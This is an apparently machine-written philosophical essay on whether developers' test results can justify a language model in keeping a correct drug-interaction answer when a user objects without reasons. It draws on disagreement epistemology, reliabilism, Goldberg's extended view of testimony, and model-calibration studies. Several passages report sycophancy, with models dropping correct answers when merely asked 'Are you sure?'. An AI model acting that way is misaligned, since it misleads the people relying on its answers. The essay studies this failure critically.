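# Can developers' evaluations justify an AI model in holding firm against a user?

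## What it would take to justify a model in holding firm

Users often dispute the answers they get from large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models test them, so they may have a fair idea of how often a model answers a given kind of question correctly. The model usually doesn't have these results during a conversation. Whether they can still help justify it in holding firm is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief.

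Suppose a user asks whether simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, is safe to take with the antibiotic clarithromycin. The model correctly answers that the patient should not take the two together, because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin and so raises the risk of serious muscle damage. The user replies that the answer is wrong but gives no reason. In the developers' tests, the model answered 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly. What, if anything, justifies the model in keeping its answer?

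Models have often abandoned correct answers when questioned. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which asking only "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Those models are old, but the figures show why developers might want a model that stands its ground.

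Holding firm (philosophers also call this steadfastness) means keeping an answer, and roughly the same confidence in it, after someone disagrees. Conciliating means moving one's answer or confidence towards that person's view. A model can reread the question or look the drugs up in a database before doing either, since the two terms describe only the answer and confidence it ends up with.

### Disagreement between equals

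The philosophical debate about these responses concerns people, and mostly people who are equally well placed to be right. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen arranges the views along a spectrum. At the conciliatory end, disagreement from someone who seems just as intelligent and well informed should typically make one much less confident. At the steadfast end, one may typically stay as confident as before. His main case has two friends who split restaurant bills in their heads. When their answers differed in the past, a calculator showed each to be right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 a head and the other $45, and neither is drunk or tired. Many people think the friend who got $43 should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

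That friend might reply that the shares are $43, so the other friend must have miscalculated. This reply uses the disputed calculation to decide who made the mistake. Christensen rules it out with a principle he calls Independence, which requires people to set aside the reasoning behind their own view when judging how much another person's should count. A reason to favour one side must come from outside the dispute, for example, that the other friend had drunk most of the wine.

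*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) gives a further argument, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, against trusting oneself a little more. In it, a copy-editor gives herself a 70% chance of being right in every dispute with an equally good colleague. After many disputes, she will be extremely confident that she has the better record, even though she has checked none of them against anything but her own opinion.

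Under Independence, the model cannot use its most obvious defence, that the two drugs do interact, because that is what the user denies. It also doesn't help the model much that nobody has shown the user to be its equal in pharmacology. The user might be a pharmacist, or might be misremembering a leaflet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement calls these unknown cases, and suggests that they plausibly call for the same response as disagreement between known equals. If nobody can tell whether the model or the user is more reliable, it makes little sense for the model to assume that it is.

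So the model needs an outside reason, and it is fairly clear what would count as one. The same entry lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed for a layperson choosing between experts, including the experts' track records and appraisals by people qualified to judge them. Developers' test results seem to be both, since they are a track record compiled by appraisers. They predate the dispute and do not rest on what the model has just worked out about these two drugs, so they are the right kind of reason by the standard of Independence. But the model in the dispute does not have these results, because they are held by its developers.

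A philosopher who rejects Independence may think the test results unnecessary. On the right reasons view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, someone who responded correctly to the original evidence may go on believing as before, even if misleading signs of error turn up later. A model that drew correctly on what it had learned about simvastatin would need no track record. But the same view implies that the friend who happened to add correctly should stay just as confident, which is hard to accept.

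Jennifer Lackey's position lies in between. If a colleague announced that 2 + 2 is not 4, she would keep her belief, partly because it was so well supported beforehand and partly because she can vouch for her own alertness and sincerity better than for her colleague's. Her steadfastness therefore depends partly on evidence about herself, and her argument would apply to a model only if the model had some equivalent evidence.

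Christensen also sketches a weaker rule, under which one has to conciliate only if there is strong outside reason to think the other person is likely to be right. An anonymous user supplies no such reason, so under this rule the model could hold firm without knowing anything about its own record. But he suggests the rule for an extreme case, in which someone challenges virtually everything one believes and leaves no neutral ground for judging the dispute. In a dispute about one pair of drugs, somebody can still consult records, reference works and examiners, so it seems too easy to excuse the model from needing any of them.

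### Warrant and access

Warrant is whatever makes a belief or an answer epistemically proper to hold, whether or not the holder can state it. The definition includes answers because a model may not have beliefs in the human sense. Access to a reason is the ability to consult it and use it in one's own thinking. For example, a pharmacist who remembers the relevant warning has access to a reason and can give it when a customer objects.

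Process reliabilism implies that a belief's warrant can depend on facts that its holder has no way of consulting. On this theory, which Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it was formed by a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and good reasoning qualify, but wishful thinking does not. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half.

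The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the objection that matters most here. Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to count this belief as justified, but BonJour thought it plainly was not.

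The model resembles Norman because it is reliable about drug interactions but may have no evidence that it is. One reliabilist reply is that people judge beliefs by mental lists of good and bad processes, which they build up from track records, and that clairvoyance looks like something on the bad list. That reply concerns how observers judge Norman, and the two cases differ there because someone has checked the model's record, while no one in BonJour's story has checked Norman's.

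### A model's evidence about its own reliability

If access matters, whether a model is justified in holding firm depends on the evidence available to it when the user objects. A human expert remembers having been right about similar things before. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) compare models with human forecasters, who write down their predictions and learn from the results, and note that current models generally lack such a history.

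A model might have some inner sense of its own correctness that makes up for this. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training two openly available models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer questions from a broad multiple-choice exam correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted it with 78.2%. Llama3-70B gets about 78% of the exam right, so a predictor that said "correct" every time would have scored about the same. A record of past results did improve prediction. A much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on the past results of eight models, predicted correctness on the exam 2.4 percentage points more accurately than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

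In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison hides any advantage a model has in judging its own answers, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions and so one can stand in for another. The researchers selected questions that one model got right and another got wrong, then trained simple classifiers to predict correctness from the models' internal states. On factual questions, a classifier that read a model's own states predicted its correctness roughly 5% better than one that read another model's. In mathematics it had no advantage. A drug interaction is a factual matter, so the model may well have a weak private signal that it is right. But the researchers needed an outside classifier to find that kind of signal, and the model's words need not convey it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*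 (2026) reports that the internal pattern that tracks a model's accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence.

Some models' stated confidence is much more trustworthy than others'. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the probabilities they gave for being right. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and reported their true chance of being right would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about level with the single human volunteer at 0.105. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

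A newer model did badly on a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open geometry problems that it had picked itself. On the 87 problems that passed an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or about 10%. Its estimates were still informative, because the problems it solved had usually received higher estimates than the ones it did not. Forecasting success on open research problems is also very different from recalling a textbook fact about two drugs, and a good current model's confidence in such a fact may be some evidence that it is right.

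However, the objection itself can change that confidence. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four measures of confidence through the same conversations, mostly with small open models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed flat, while the probability the model assigned to its own wording often rose. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that three older models were biased toward keeping their first choices, yet also gave too much weight to advice against them. If a model's confidence drops because the user objected, the drop isn't independent evidence that the user is right. Confidence that survives the objection may also reflect a bias toward the first answer.

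Showing a model its record only partly solves the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of paid coding jobs, half of them beyond the model's ability, and kept the results of earlier jobs in view. Some models became less overconfident and chose their jobs much better. Others hardly changed, and all of them continued to overestimate their chances of success. A model can therefore have its record in view and still lack access in the sense defined above.

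### Three questions

It is easy to slide from "the developers know the model is good at this" to "the model is right to stick to its answer". At least three questions get run together on the way:

- Is the answer warranted?
- Is keeping the answer under challenge warranted?
- Were the developers justified in building a model that keeps it?

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a case that separates whether an agent was justified in reaching a conclusion from whether it is justified in keeping it. An AI agent examines some software and soundly concludes that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective. The evaluator has found no particular error, and this time the warning is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what the warning changes. Some hold that it is a defeater,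 something that removes or weakens a warrant, so the agent should give the conclusion up. On Titelbaum's view, the agent should keep it. Others think the code can go on justifying the conclusion while the warning justifies the agent in thinking it unjustified, though that combination is uncomfortable.

Like the evaluator's warning, the user's bare objection gives the model a reason to doubt its reliability, but a much weaker one, because nobody knows how often this user is right. The objection should therefore weaken the justification for the model's answer less than the warning does, perhaps very little. Justin, who defends conciliation, grants that whether doubts about one's reliability should change one's answer at all is still unsettled. So a reliabilist who says the model's original answer was warranted has not yet shown whether the model may keep it.

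The developers' question is about a policy, and Agolli discusses an argument by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that fits it well. She argues that a disposition should be judged by how often it leads to success, compared with the other dispositions the agent could have had. If an agent cannot tell good warnings from misleading ones, and most warnings are good, it does better to yield every time, even though it will sometimes abandon a correct conclusion. If most objections are mistaken, holding firm may do better. Agolli himself contends that some AI agents may be able to tell good warnings from misleading ones, at least imperfectly, and should not follow either rule blindly. He adds that criticism can be a good reason to check a conclusion without being a good reason to withdraw it.

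Evidence on how models respond to challenges gives developers some reason to care about that middle course. In Tran's experiments, an empty "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers and rarely fixed wrong ones, which supports firmness. But those answers were short, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an equally uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself when it has room to reason before replying. A model that never changed its answer would miss those corrections.

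A justified policy can still give the wrong result in a particular conversation. Conversely, developers who ran no tests might by luck release a model that is excellent on drug interactions. A reliabilist could call that model's answers warranted and still think the developers reckless.

Developers' test results bear most directly on the developers' own decision. Whether the results also justify the model in keeping its answer about simvastatin depends on whose evidence counts, and there are four positions to consider. One extends the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's view that a speaker's thinking is part of the process that forms a hearer's belief. Goldberg wrote about people and did not apply his view to models, but on this extension the developers' testing is part of the process behind the model's answer. A second position is that the developers' reasons can justify the model directly, as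 one person's reasons are sometimes said to justify another person's belief. A third treats the model as an instrument, like a thermometer, which needs no justification of its own because its designers have tested it and take responsibility for its readings. The fourth is that evidence justifies a model in holding firm only if the model itself can consult and use it. On this view, a model that cannot see its record of 95 in 100 may have to become less sure of a correct answer because a stranger said it was wrong.

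## Goldberg's view that another person's thinking can be part of forming a belief

If a belief is justified when a reliable process formed it, its justification depends heavily on where that process begins. When a patient believes what her doctor tells her, the process might begin when she hears the doctor speak, or earlier, with the examination and the doctor's reasoning about it. Goldberg (2010), in *Relying on Others*, argues that it begins earlier. A language model's answers also depend on the thinking of many people, including those who wrote about simvastatin in books and journals. If Goldberg's view extends to models, some of that thinking is part of the process that produces the answer, and the answer could be warranted because of work that the model cannot consult.

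### From memory to testimony

Goldberg argues against what he calls process individualism, the doctrine that all the cognitive processes that help form or sustain a person's beliefs take place in that person's own mind or brain. The serious version of the doctrine is that reliabilists should look only at what went on inside the believer when they assess whether a belief is justified. Read literally, the doctrine is hard to accept, since other people's thinking plainly helps to cause many beliefs. Goldberg calls the combination of process reliabilism and process individualism "orthodox reliabilism". Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, suspects that actual reliabilists may not all fit this description, but accepts it for the sake of argument.

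The argument starts from two hearers. The first believes something true that a competent and sincere speaker tells her. The second believes a speaker who is trying to mislead her but says something true by accident. For example, he thinks the last train leaves at nine and tells her ten so that she will miss it, not knowing that the timetable has changed to ten. Both hearers now have a true belief, and both did the same thing to get it, but only the first has knowledge. Goldberg and his opponents agree on this but disagree about what the second hearer is missing.

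An orthodox reliabilist can say that she is justified but unlucky. That would make hers a Gettier case, in which a belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge because it is true by accident. In a well-known example, a driver passes through countryside full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is globally reliable, meaning reliable across the situations in which people ordinarily use it, so he is justified in believing that he sees a barn. But it isn't locally reliable, because in this countryside he would have mistaken a fake for a barn, so he doesn't know that he sees one. In the same way, believing what people say may be reliable in general but unreliable when the speaker is a liar.

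Goldberg thinks the liar's hearer isn't even justified, because the process that formed her belief includes the liar's thinking. He includes it by analogy with memory. If someone decides on a hunch that her cousin was born in May and remembers this perfectly for ten years, her good memory doesn't make the belief justified. Goldman had already allowed for this by distinguishing processes that start from beliefs, such as memory and inference, from those that don't, such as perception. When a process starts from a belief, reliabilists also assess whatever produced that belief, because even a good process gives unreliable results from unreliable inputs.

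Testimony does not quite fit Goldman's category, because a hearer takes in a statement and not a belief. So Goldberg widens the category. As Gerken sets it out, a process belongs to the wider category if it meets three conditions:

- It is a cognitive process, and the reliability of its outputs is a function of the reliability of its inputs.
- It has inputs whose reliability is open to assessment.
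- Each of those inputs is itself the output of a cognitive process whose reliability is open to assessment.

Believing what someone says meets all of them. How often a hearer ends up with the truth depends on how reliable the statements are, and speakers produce those statements by perceiving, remembering and reasoning. Goldberg therefore concludes that the testimony, and the thinking that produced it, are part of the process that forms the hearer's belief. This extendedness hypothesis concerns only what reliabilists should assess, and Goldberg stays neutral on whether a person's mind can literally extend into the outside world.

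He also offers a more general reason for treating memory and testimony alike. Someone who remembers relies on her earlier self for information, and an assessment of her belief should include the earlier thinking she relies on. A hearer relies on a speaker in much the same way. In *Testimonial reliance* (2022), Goldberg argues that relying on a speaker has epistemically relevant features that individualist theories of testimony cannot represent. However, not all dependence on other people extends the belief-forming process. For example, he gives a different account of cases where someone concludes that something hasn't happened because she would have heard about it by now.

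### Whether individualists can explain the same cases

Gerken objects that the three conditions are too broad. Perceptual beliefs plausibly arise from representations produced by earlier stages of the visual system, and those stages can be more or less reliable. If they count as cognitive processes, perception meets the conditions too. This is awkward for Goldberg, who argues against modelling testimony on perception and needs the conditions to distinguish the two. Gerken suspects that Goldberg has tailored the category to fit testimony.

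Critics have also pointed to beliefs that depend on other people's thinking even though nobody has told the believer anything. A walker who sees a crowd hurrying indoors may conclude that a storm is coming, and whether he is right depends on how well the people in the crowd judged the weather. Goldberg could appeal to reliance and say that the walker treats the crowd as evidence and does not take anyone's word, but the three conditions alone don't distinguish between the two.

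Gerken's other, more fundamental objection to the comparison is that the woman who remembers her hunch formed the belief badly herself, while the liar's hearer did nothing wrong. An individualist can therefore accept that the process behind a remembered belief includes how it was first formed, because the whole process belongs to one person, without accepting that such a process can include another person's thinking. Goldberg's point about reliance is a partial reply, but the two sides disagree about whether relying on another person is enough like relying on oneself.

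Goldberg describes a case he thinks individualists cannot explain. A speaker briefly glimpses something familiar-looking that is partly hidden, some way off and in poor light. She identifies it correctly and says so, but her glimpse was not quite good enough for knowledge. She is sincere and usually very reliable, and so are the people around her. According to Goldberg, a hearer who believes her doesn't know either, and it is hard to attribute this to an unreliable environment, as one can with the fake barns. He concludes that the hearer lacks justification because the speaker's process fell just short.

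Gerken replies that individualists already need to explain how a generally reliable process can go wrong on one occasion. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, someone sees a rock that looks just like a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from view. The person's eyesight is good and the field may be ordinary, yet on this occasion eyesight led to a true belief only by luck. Individualists say that this person is justified but doesn't know, and they can say the same about the hearer whose informant had a poor glimpse. Gerken offers this reply tentatively, because reliabilists normally ascribe reliability to a type of process, not to a single use of it. One can also doubt that the hearer lacks knowledge when the speaker came so close.

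In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker develops an individualist account of testimony. She follows Goldman in placing the method of forming beliefs inside the hearer, and asks whether the hearer would detect and reject the false statements she might easily encounter. A hearer can pass this test by having a good filter, or by living among people who would not easily tell her anything false. Experiments in social psychology suggest that people are poor at spotting liars from their behaviour. Fricker does not think this shows that their filters fail in everyday life, where they can also use what they know about who is likely to be honest and competent. On this account, other people's reliability still matters a great deal, but as part of the hearer's environment.

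Gerken calls his reservations inconclusive, which seems right. He shows that the paired hearers do not force anyone to accept the extendedness hypothesis, but not that the individualist explanation is better.

### The doctor who only pretends to test

Frederick Schmitt objects with a case where Goldberg's verdict looks harsh. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and tells her that she certainly has it, and she believes him. Now suppose the test only looks thorough and the doctor is irresponsibly guessing. The extendedness hypothesis implies that the patient is then not justified in believing him, but Schmitt thinks she is as justified as the patient whose doctor did the work. He also considers a patient who hallucinates the entire visit and one whose doctor fakes the test, and he thinks the second may be just as justified.

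Goldberg replies that the only support he can see for this verdict is that the patient cannot tell the cases apart. But she also cannot tell the hallucination from a real visit, and Schmitt does not give the same verdict in that case. Goldberg adds that two hearers may be equally careful without being equally justified. He argues that if reliabilists granted the guesser's patient the same justification, they would break the link between justification and truth that their theory is meant to explain.

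Gerken thinks the link still holds. If doctors in the area are generally reliable about medical matters, which Schmitt and Goldberg leave open, then the patient's practice of believing doctors usually leads her to the truth, even if one of them guesses. She also doesn't need to know how reliable doctors are. Her justification depends on facts about the society she lives in, but the process being assessed is still her own.

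This is a good reply, but it depends on how we describe what the patient is doing. She is both believing a doctor, which is a reliable way to form beliefs, and believing a doctor who is guessing, which is unreliable. Reliabilists call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and Goldberg deliberately sets it aside. He and Gerken both tie justification to truth, but they reach different verdicts because they assess different parts of what happened.

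### Who gets the credit

John Greco starts from a different theory, that knowing something is a kind of achievement in which the knower has a true belief because of his or her own ability. Jennifer Lackey argues that testimony does not fit this theory, using the example of a traveller called Morris. He arrives at a Chicago station, asks the first adult he sees the way to the Sears Tower, and gets perfect directions. He seems to know the way, although the credit apparently belongs to the passer-by. According to Green (2013), in *Evaluating distributed cognition*, Greco replies that the story leaves out whether Morris can tell good informants from bad ones. If he can, and that ability explains his success, he deserves enough of the credit to count as knowing.

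Young children's knowledge is harder to explain, because they learn from their parents and teachers without being able to tell good testimony from bad. Greco, in *Discrimination and Testimonial Knowledge* (2007), credits Goldberg with drawing attention to the problem but rejects his solution. He proposes instead that knowledge has a social dimension that earlier discussions had missed. So even a theory built around individual achievement must include a role for other people.

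Green thinks the theory should give other people a much larger role. He imagines Lydia, a scientist who measures the solar energy reaching the atmosphere while global warming is still an emerging theory. She comes to believe that warming is happening, partly from her own results and partly from what people in her subfield take for granted. Those assumptions are trustworthy only because several other fields have been correcting and reinforcing them, and Lydia cannot see this. She could not tell her situation from one in which the assumptions were worthless, so Greco's answer about Morris would seem to imply that she doesn't know warming is happening. Green would rather adapt the theory so that it can credit skill spread across a community.

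Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, is less hopeful about credit. He distinguishes selecting an outside resource, setting up the arrangement for using it, and deciding whether to accept what it supplies. Some people do all three and others do hardly any. If a theory requires the person to contribute "significantly", its defenders must specify how much is enough, and Michaelian doubts that they can do so without being vague. He returns to reliabilism, which doesn't require a significant contribution from the person.

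A language model's developers select its training texts and set up its training. The model might get some credit for what it does with a question, but most of the credit would go elsewhere. That would not show that its answers lack warrant, because Greco's theory is about knowledge, and on most views a belief can be justified without being knowledge. Even if the model deserves little credit, we can still ask whether the process behind its answer was reliable when considering whether it may keep that answer.

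### The people behind a model's answer

Applying Goldberg's view to a model means putting the model in the hearer's place. In the main stage of training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In later stages, people may write example answers or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the software adjusts the weights again to favour answers like the ones they wrote or chose. When a user asks about simvastatin, the model may have none of these texts to read, and it answers using the weights from training.

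Much of this fits the three conditions. Pharmacologists studied how clarithromycin affects the breakdown of simvastatin, and other people wrote their findings into reference works. Those texts are the outputs of thinking whose reliability can be assessed. The reliability of the model's answers also depends on the texts, since a model that learned from false statements about drugs would tend to repeat them. The requirement that the process be cognitive is the most open to dispute, because people disagree about whether a model thinks. But a reliabilist can count how often a process yields true answers without settling that question.

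The view also changes how we should judge some cases. Suppose two models give the same correct warning about simvastatin. One learned it from texts by people who had studied the interaction. The other learned it from a website whose author invented warnings to frighten customers away from a competitor's drugs, one of which happened to be true. These models resemble the paired hearers. If Goldberg's view extends to models, the second model's warning is not warranted, even though it is true and the model handled its source in the ordinary way. Both models would pass a test with a single question about simvastatin, but a longer test would probably distinguish them, since few of the invented warnings would be true.

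The comparison with a hearer is loose, partly because the pharmacologists were writing for doctors and students, not for the model. In that respect the model is somewhat like the walker watching the crowd. But it took in statements, not just behaviour, and a person can learn from a conversation she overhears. If reliance is what matters, requiring the speaker to have had this particular listener in mind seems too strict.

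Models also blend their sources, and can combine several true statements into a false answer. The share of true statements in the training texts therefore doesn't determine the share of true answers. Human memory has a milder version of this problem. Michaelian describes how recollection combines and transforms information from various sources, so that people risk accepting an inaccurate picture of their own past. Goldberg's condition requires only that the output's reliability depend on the input's, so the process in between can still raise or lower reliability.

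The closest human parallel to a model in training may be Greco's young child. During the main stage of training, the model does not assess a text and decide to disbelieve it. Developers do some of that assessment beforehand by removing spam and other poor material from the collection. In Fricker's terms, the model starts with little filter of its own and depends on a protected environment. In Goldberg's terms, the developers' choice of texts looks like a candidate for inclusion in the belief-forming process, since they judge sources for the model as a more experienced hearer would for herself.

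Goldberg extends the process of forming a belief through other people but not through a mere mechanism such as a clock, a restriction he defends in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012). The restriction excludes training software, which is nobody's thinking. Developers also sometimes train a model on text or ratings that another model produced, and the restriction excludes that model too. Including these sources requires something like Michaelian's "distributed reliabilism", which lets the process run through technology that handles information as well as through other people. His version suits language models better than Goldberg's, but adopting it means giving up Goldberg's restriction.

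### Producing an answer and checking it

This does not yet cover the developers' test results. Suppose they finished training the model in March and tested it on drug interactions in April, when it scored 95%. In May a user asks about simvastatin. If the developers had cancelled the April test and released the model anyway, it would have reached the same answer in the same way. Unlike the people who wrote the pharmacology texts, the people who ran the test did not help to produce that answer.

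In the strep-throat case, the conscientious doctor's examination is part of the process because what he finds in the patient's throat determines what he tells her. An evaluation is more like a hospital committee reviewing the doctor's old diagnoses to see how many were right. If the committee finds that 95% were correct, it has learned something important about him, but it has not helped to diagnose anyone. Even if the April test included a question about simvastatin and clarithromycin, the examiners only marked an answer that the model could already give.

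A defender of the extended view could say that this example is artificial, because developers use evaluations to decide what to do next. Suppose an early version of the model scored only 80%, mostly because it missed interactions with antibiotics. The developers added more pharmacology references, trained the model further, and raised its score to 95%. The early evaluation is now part of the causal history of the answer about simvastatin. Without it, the model might have said that the two drugs were safe together.

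The electricity supply is also part of the answer's history, but Goldberg counts only cognitive processes. The developers' reasoning about the score is cognitive, so we need another test to decide whether it helped produce the answer or only led to work that did. The idea of garbage in, garbage out suggests asking whether a mistake in the evaluation would show up as a mistake in the model's answers.

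Suppose the examiners' answer key wrongly listed simvastatin and clarithromycin as a safe combination. If the developers used the score only to decide that the model needed more references, the model would still learn from those references that the combination is dangerous. The faulty key would distort the score and perhaps waste some money. If the developers instead rewarded the model during training for agreeing with the key, it would learn to call the combination safe. The key would then be an input like any textbook, and the people who wrote it would be among those whose thinking helped form the answer.

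By that point, though, the evaluation has become part of the training. A model that has learned the answers to the test questions may do well on them without being any good at similar ones, so its score is no longer strong evidence of its reliability. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the extended view to bring test results into a dispute. The developers' results seemed useful against the user's objection because they were an independent check on the model's answers, but the more directly an evaluation helps to produce those answers, the less it can serve as an independent check on them.

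The test about mistakes doesn't settle every case. A careless evaluation might miss the weakness with antibiotics, and the model would then give worse answers than it would have after a careful one. One could say that the reliability of the answers therefore depends on the reliability of the evaluation, and so count the evaluation as part of forming the belief. But by the same reasoning, the developers' meeting about which references they could afford would also count, if good judgement there led to better answers. Gerken's objection that the conditions admit too much is stronger here than it was for perception.

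Release decisions raise a different difficulty. Suppose developers have two finished versions of a model, scoring 95% and 80%, and release the better one. Their choice makes the answers users get more reliable without changing any answer that either version would give, much as licensing examinations raise the reliability of the doctors patients see. Whether the evaluation counts as part of the process again depends on how one describes the process. If the process is answering by this particular model, it was already 95% reliable before the developers chose it, but if it is answering by whichever model the company releases, some of its reliability comes from their choice.

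A user deciding whether to trust the company's model would naturally use the broader description. Gerken's patient can be justified in believing doctors because doctors in her area are generally reliable, and licensing may be part of why they are. Careful release testing could likewise help to justify users in accepting what a model tells them. But in the simvastatin dispute it is the model that needs justification for not giving way to the user, and how it reached its answer did not change when the developers chose it over the weaker version.

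### Reliability without the evidence

Developers can influence the dispute more directly by working on how the model responds to objections. Process individualism covers how beliefs are sustained as well as how they are formed, and Goldberg's alternative can cover both too. Suppose developers see the model abandon correct answers when users object without giving reasons. They then write training dialogues in which the assistant keeps its correct answers and gives up its mistaken ones. Their judgements about which answers it should keep become part of the process by which the model keeps its answer about simvastatin. On a reliabilist view, how good the result is depends on how often the answers the model keeps are true. Training that rewarded the model for never changing its mind would make it firmer without improving its judgement.

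Even on the extended view, the developers' evidence has no role of its own in warranting the model's answers. Suppose two companies release identical copies of a model, but only one company has tested it. Both copies warn a user about simvastatin and keep the warning when he objects. The same writers, raters and training lie behind both answers, so on this view they are equally warranted. That would still be true if the company that ran the tests lost its results. If an earlier evaluation had led to better decisions during training, the answers would be better warranted because they were more often true, but a lucky guess about which references to add would have helped just as much.

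So the extended view can count what the developers' raters and writers put into the model as part of forming its belief, and perhaps some of the judgement developers used in choosing its sources. It can count what they learned from an evaluation only to the extent that they used it to change how the model answers. It excludes the 95% score for the finished model and any later monitoring and incident reports, unless the developers train another version on them. The developers know from the score that the answer about simvastatin comes from a reliable process, but the process would be just as reliable if they had never found out. To hold that their knowledge itself helps to justify the model, one needs the stronger claim that one party's reasons can justify another's belief. Schmitt has defended this claim for people, calling such reasons "transindividual reasons".

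## Whether reasons that only the developers have can justify the model

If developers' reasons could justify a model's answers, a tested copy of a model might be more justified in holding firm than an identical untested one. The philosophers who defend shared reasons were writing about people telling one another things and did not apply the idea to language models. Whether it extends to models therefore depends largely on whether the relation between developers and a model is like that between a speaker and a hearer.

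### Good reasons to trust an expert

People have very little of the evidence for what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of his own belief that relativity physics is correct. He cannot read the books that support it, and he suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to learn how. If beliefs like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each would have a smaller share of the relevant evidence. Hardwig finds this paradoxical and concludes that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it.

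More unusually, Hardwig holds that the layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert has done the necessary research, not evidence for the claim itself. When she learns of that research, the case for the claim gets no stronger. If two experts disagree, her trust in one does not count against the other's evidence, because only the first expert's own evidence does that. Hardwig accepts that some philosophers will still want to call the expert's opinion evidence, but he says most of his conclusions require only that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

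Hardwig also thinks that a layperson who disagrees with an expert should usually defer. She may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is good, and she may have to accept that judgment even if she still finds her objection convincing. The main exceptions are when she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or unwilling to admit a mistake. So if a user has good reason to regard a model as an expert on drug interactions, Hardwig's argument suggests that the user should defer to it.

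The developers are in the layperson's position and the model is in the expert's, because the developers may know very little about simvastatin but do know that the model usually answers such questions correctly. Their test results justify them in accepting the model's warning. The results can also help a user who trusts the developers, because Hardwig allows longer chains in which one person vouches for another, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist. Neither chain gives the model a reason to trust itself, and Hardwig requires even a layperson to have good reasons of her own.

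Hardwig does suggest another way to share reasons. His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who sorted through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they were studying. No one could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. He thinks that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it, and its members can say "we know" but not "I know".

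One could try to say the same of a model and its developers. The model supplies the warning about simvastatin, the developers supply evidence that such warnings are usually right, and together they know that the drugs are dangerous. But the physicists knowingly relied on one another, whereas the model may know nothing about the developers' record, even though they know about its own. And if only the group knows, the company may be justified in standing by the answer without the model being justified in keeping it.

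### Believing on someone else's grounds

In his 1993 paper *Content Preservation*, Tyler Burge asks less of the hearer than Hardwig does. He divides warrant into justifications, which are reasons a person can consult, and entitlements, which she can have without understanding them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes an entitlement as a right to hold a belief without available evidence for it. Burge thinks we are entitled to accept what others present as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it.

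That entitlement is only the hearer's own share of the warrant. She gains knowledge only if her source is warranted too, and Burge calls all the support for her belief, hers and her source's, its extended body of justification. When a patient accepts a diagnosis, her own share is her entitlement to take the doctor's word, and the extended body also includes what the doctor learned from the tests. Burge's account relies on a comparison with memory, which Malmgren discusses in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier steps available. Burge holds that memory adds no support to those steps and only preserves the support they already had. He thinks that hearing or reading someone's words plays the same role when a belief passes from one person to another.

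Schmitt makes the most direct claim in a 2006 chapter on transindividual reasons. According to Peet and Pitcovski's *Lost in Transmission*, he holds that a hearer's belief rests on "the very grounds" that the speaker's belief rests on. If a doctor tells a patient that she is ill, the doctor's test results are then the patient's reason for believing it, even though she has never seen them.

One argument for this view is that the alternatives seem too strict. *Justification, sociality, and autonomy* (Schmitt 1987) describes an extreme individualism, associated with Locke, on which nobody is justified in believing anything on another person's word. A milder form, associated with Hume, requires the hearer to be justified in believing that the testimony comes from a reliable source. But *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that three-year-olds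 have not lived long enough to meet even that requirement, and that a traveller who asks a stranger the way may not meet it either. If they are still justified, something besides their own reasons must help to justify them.

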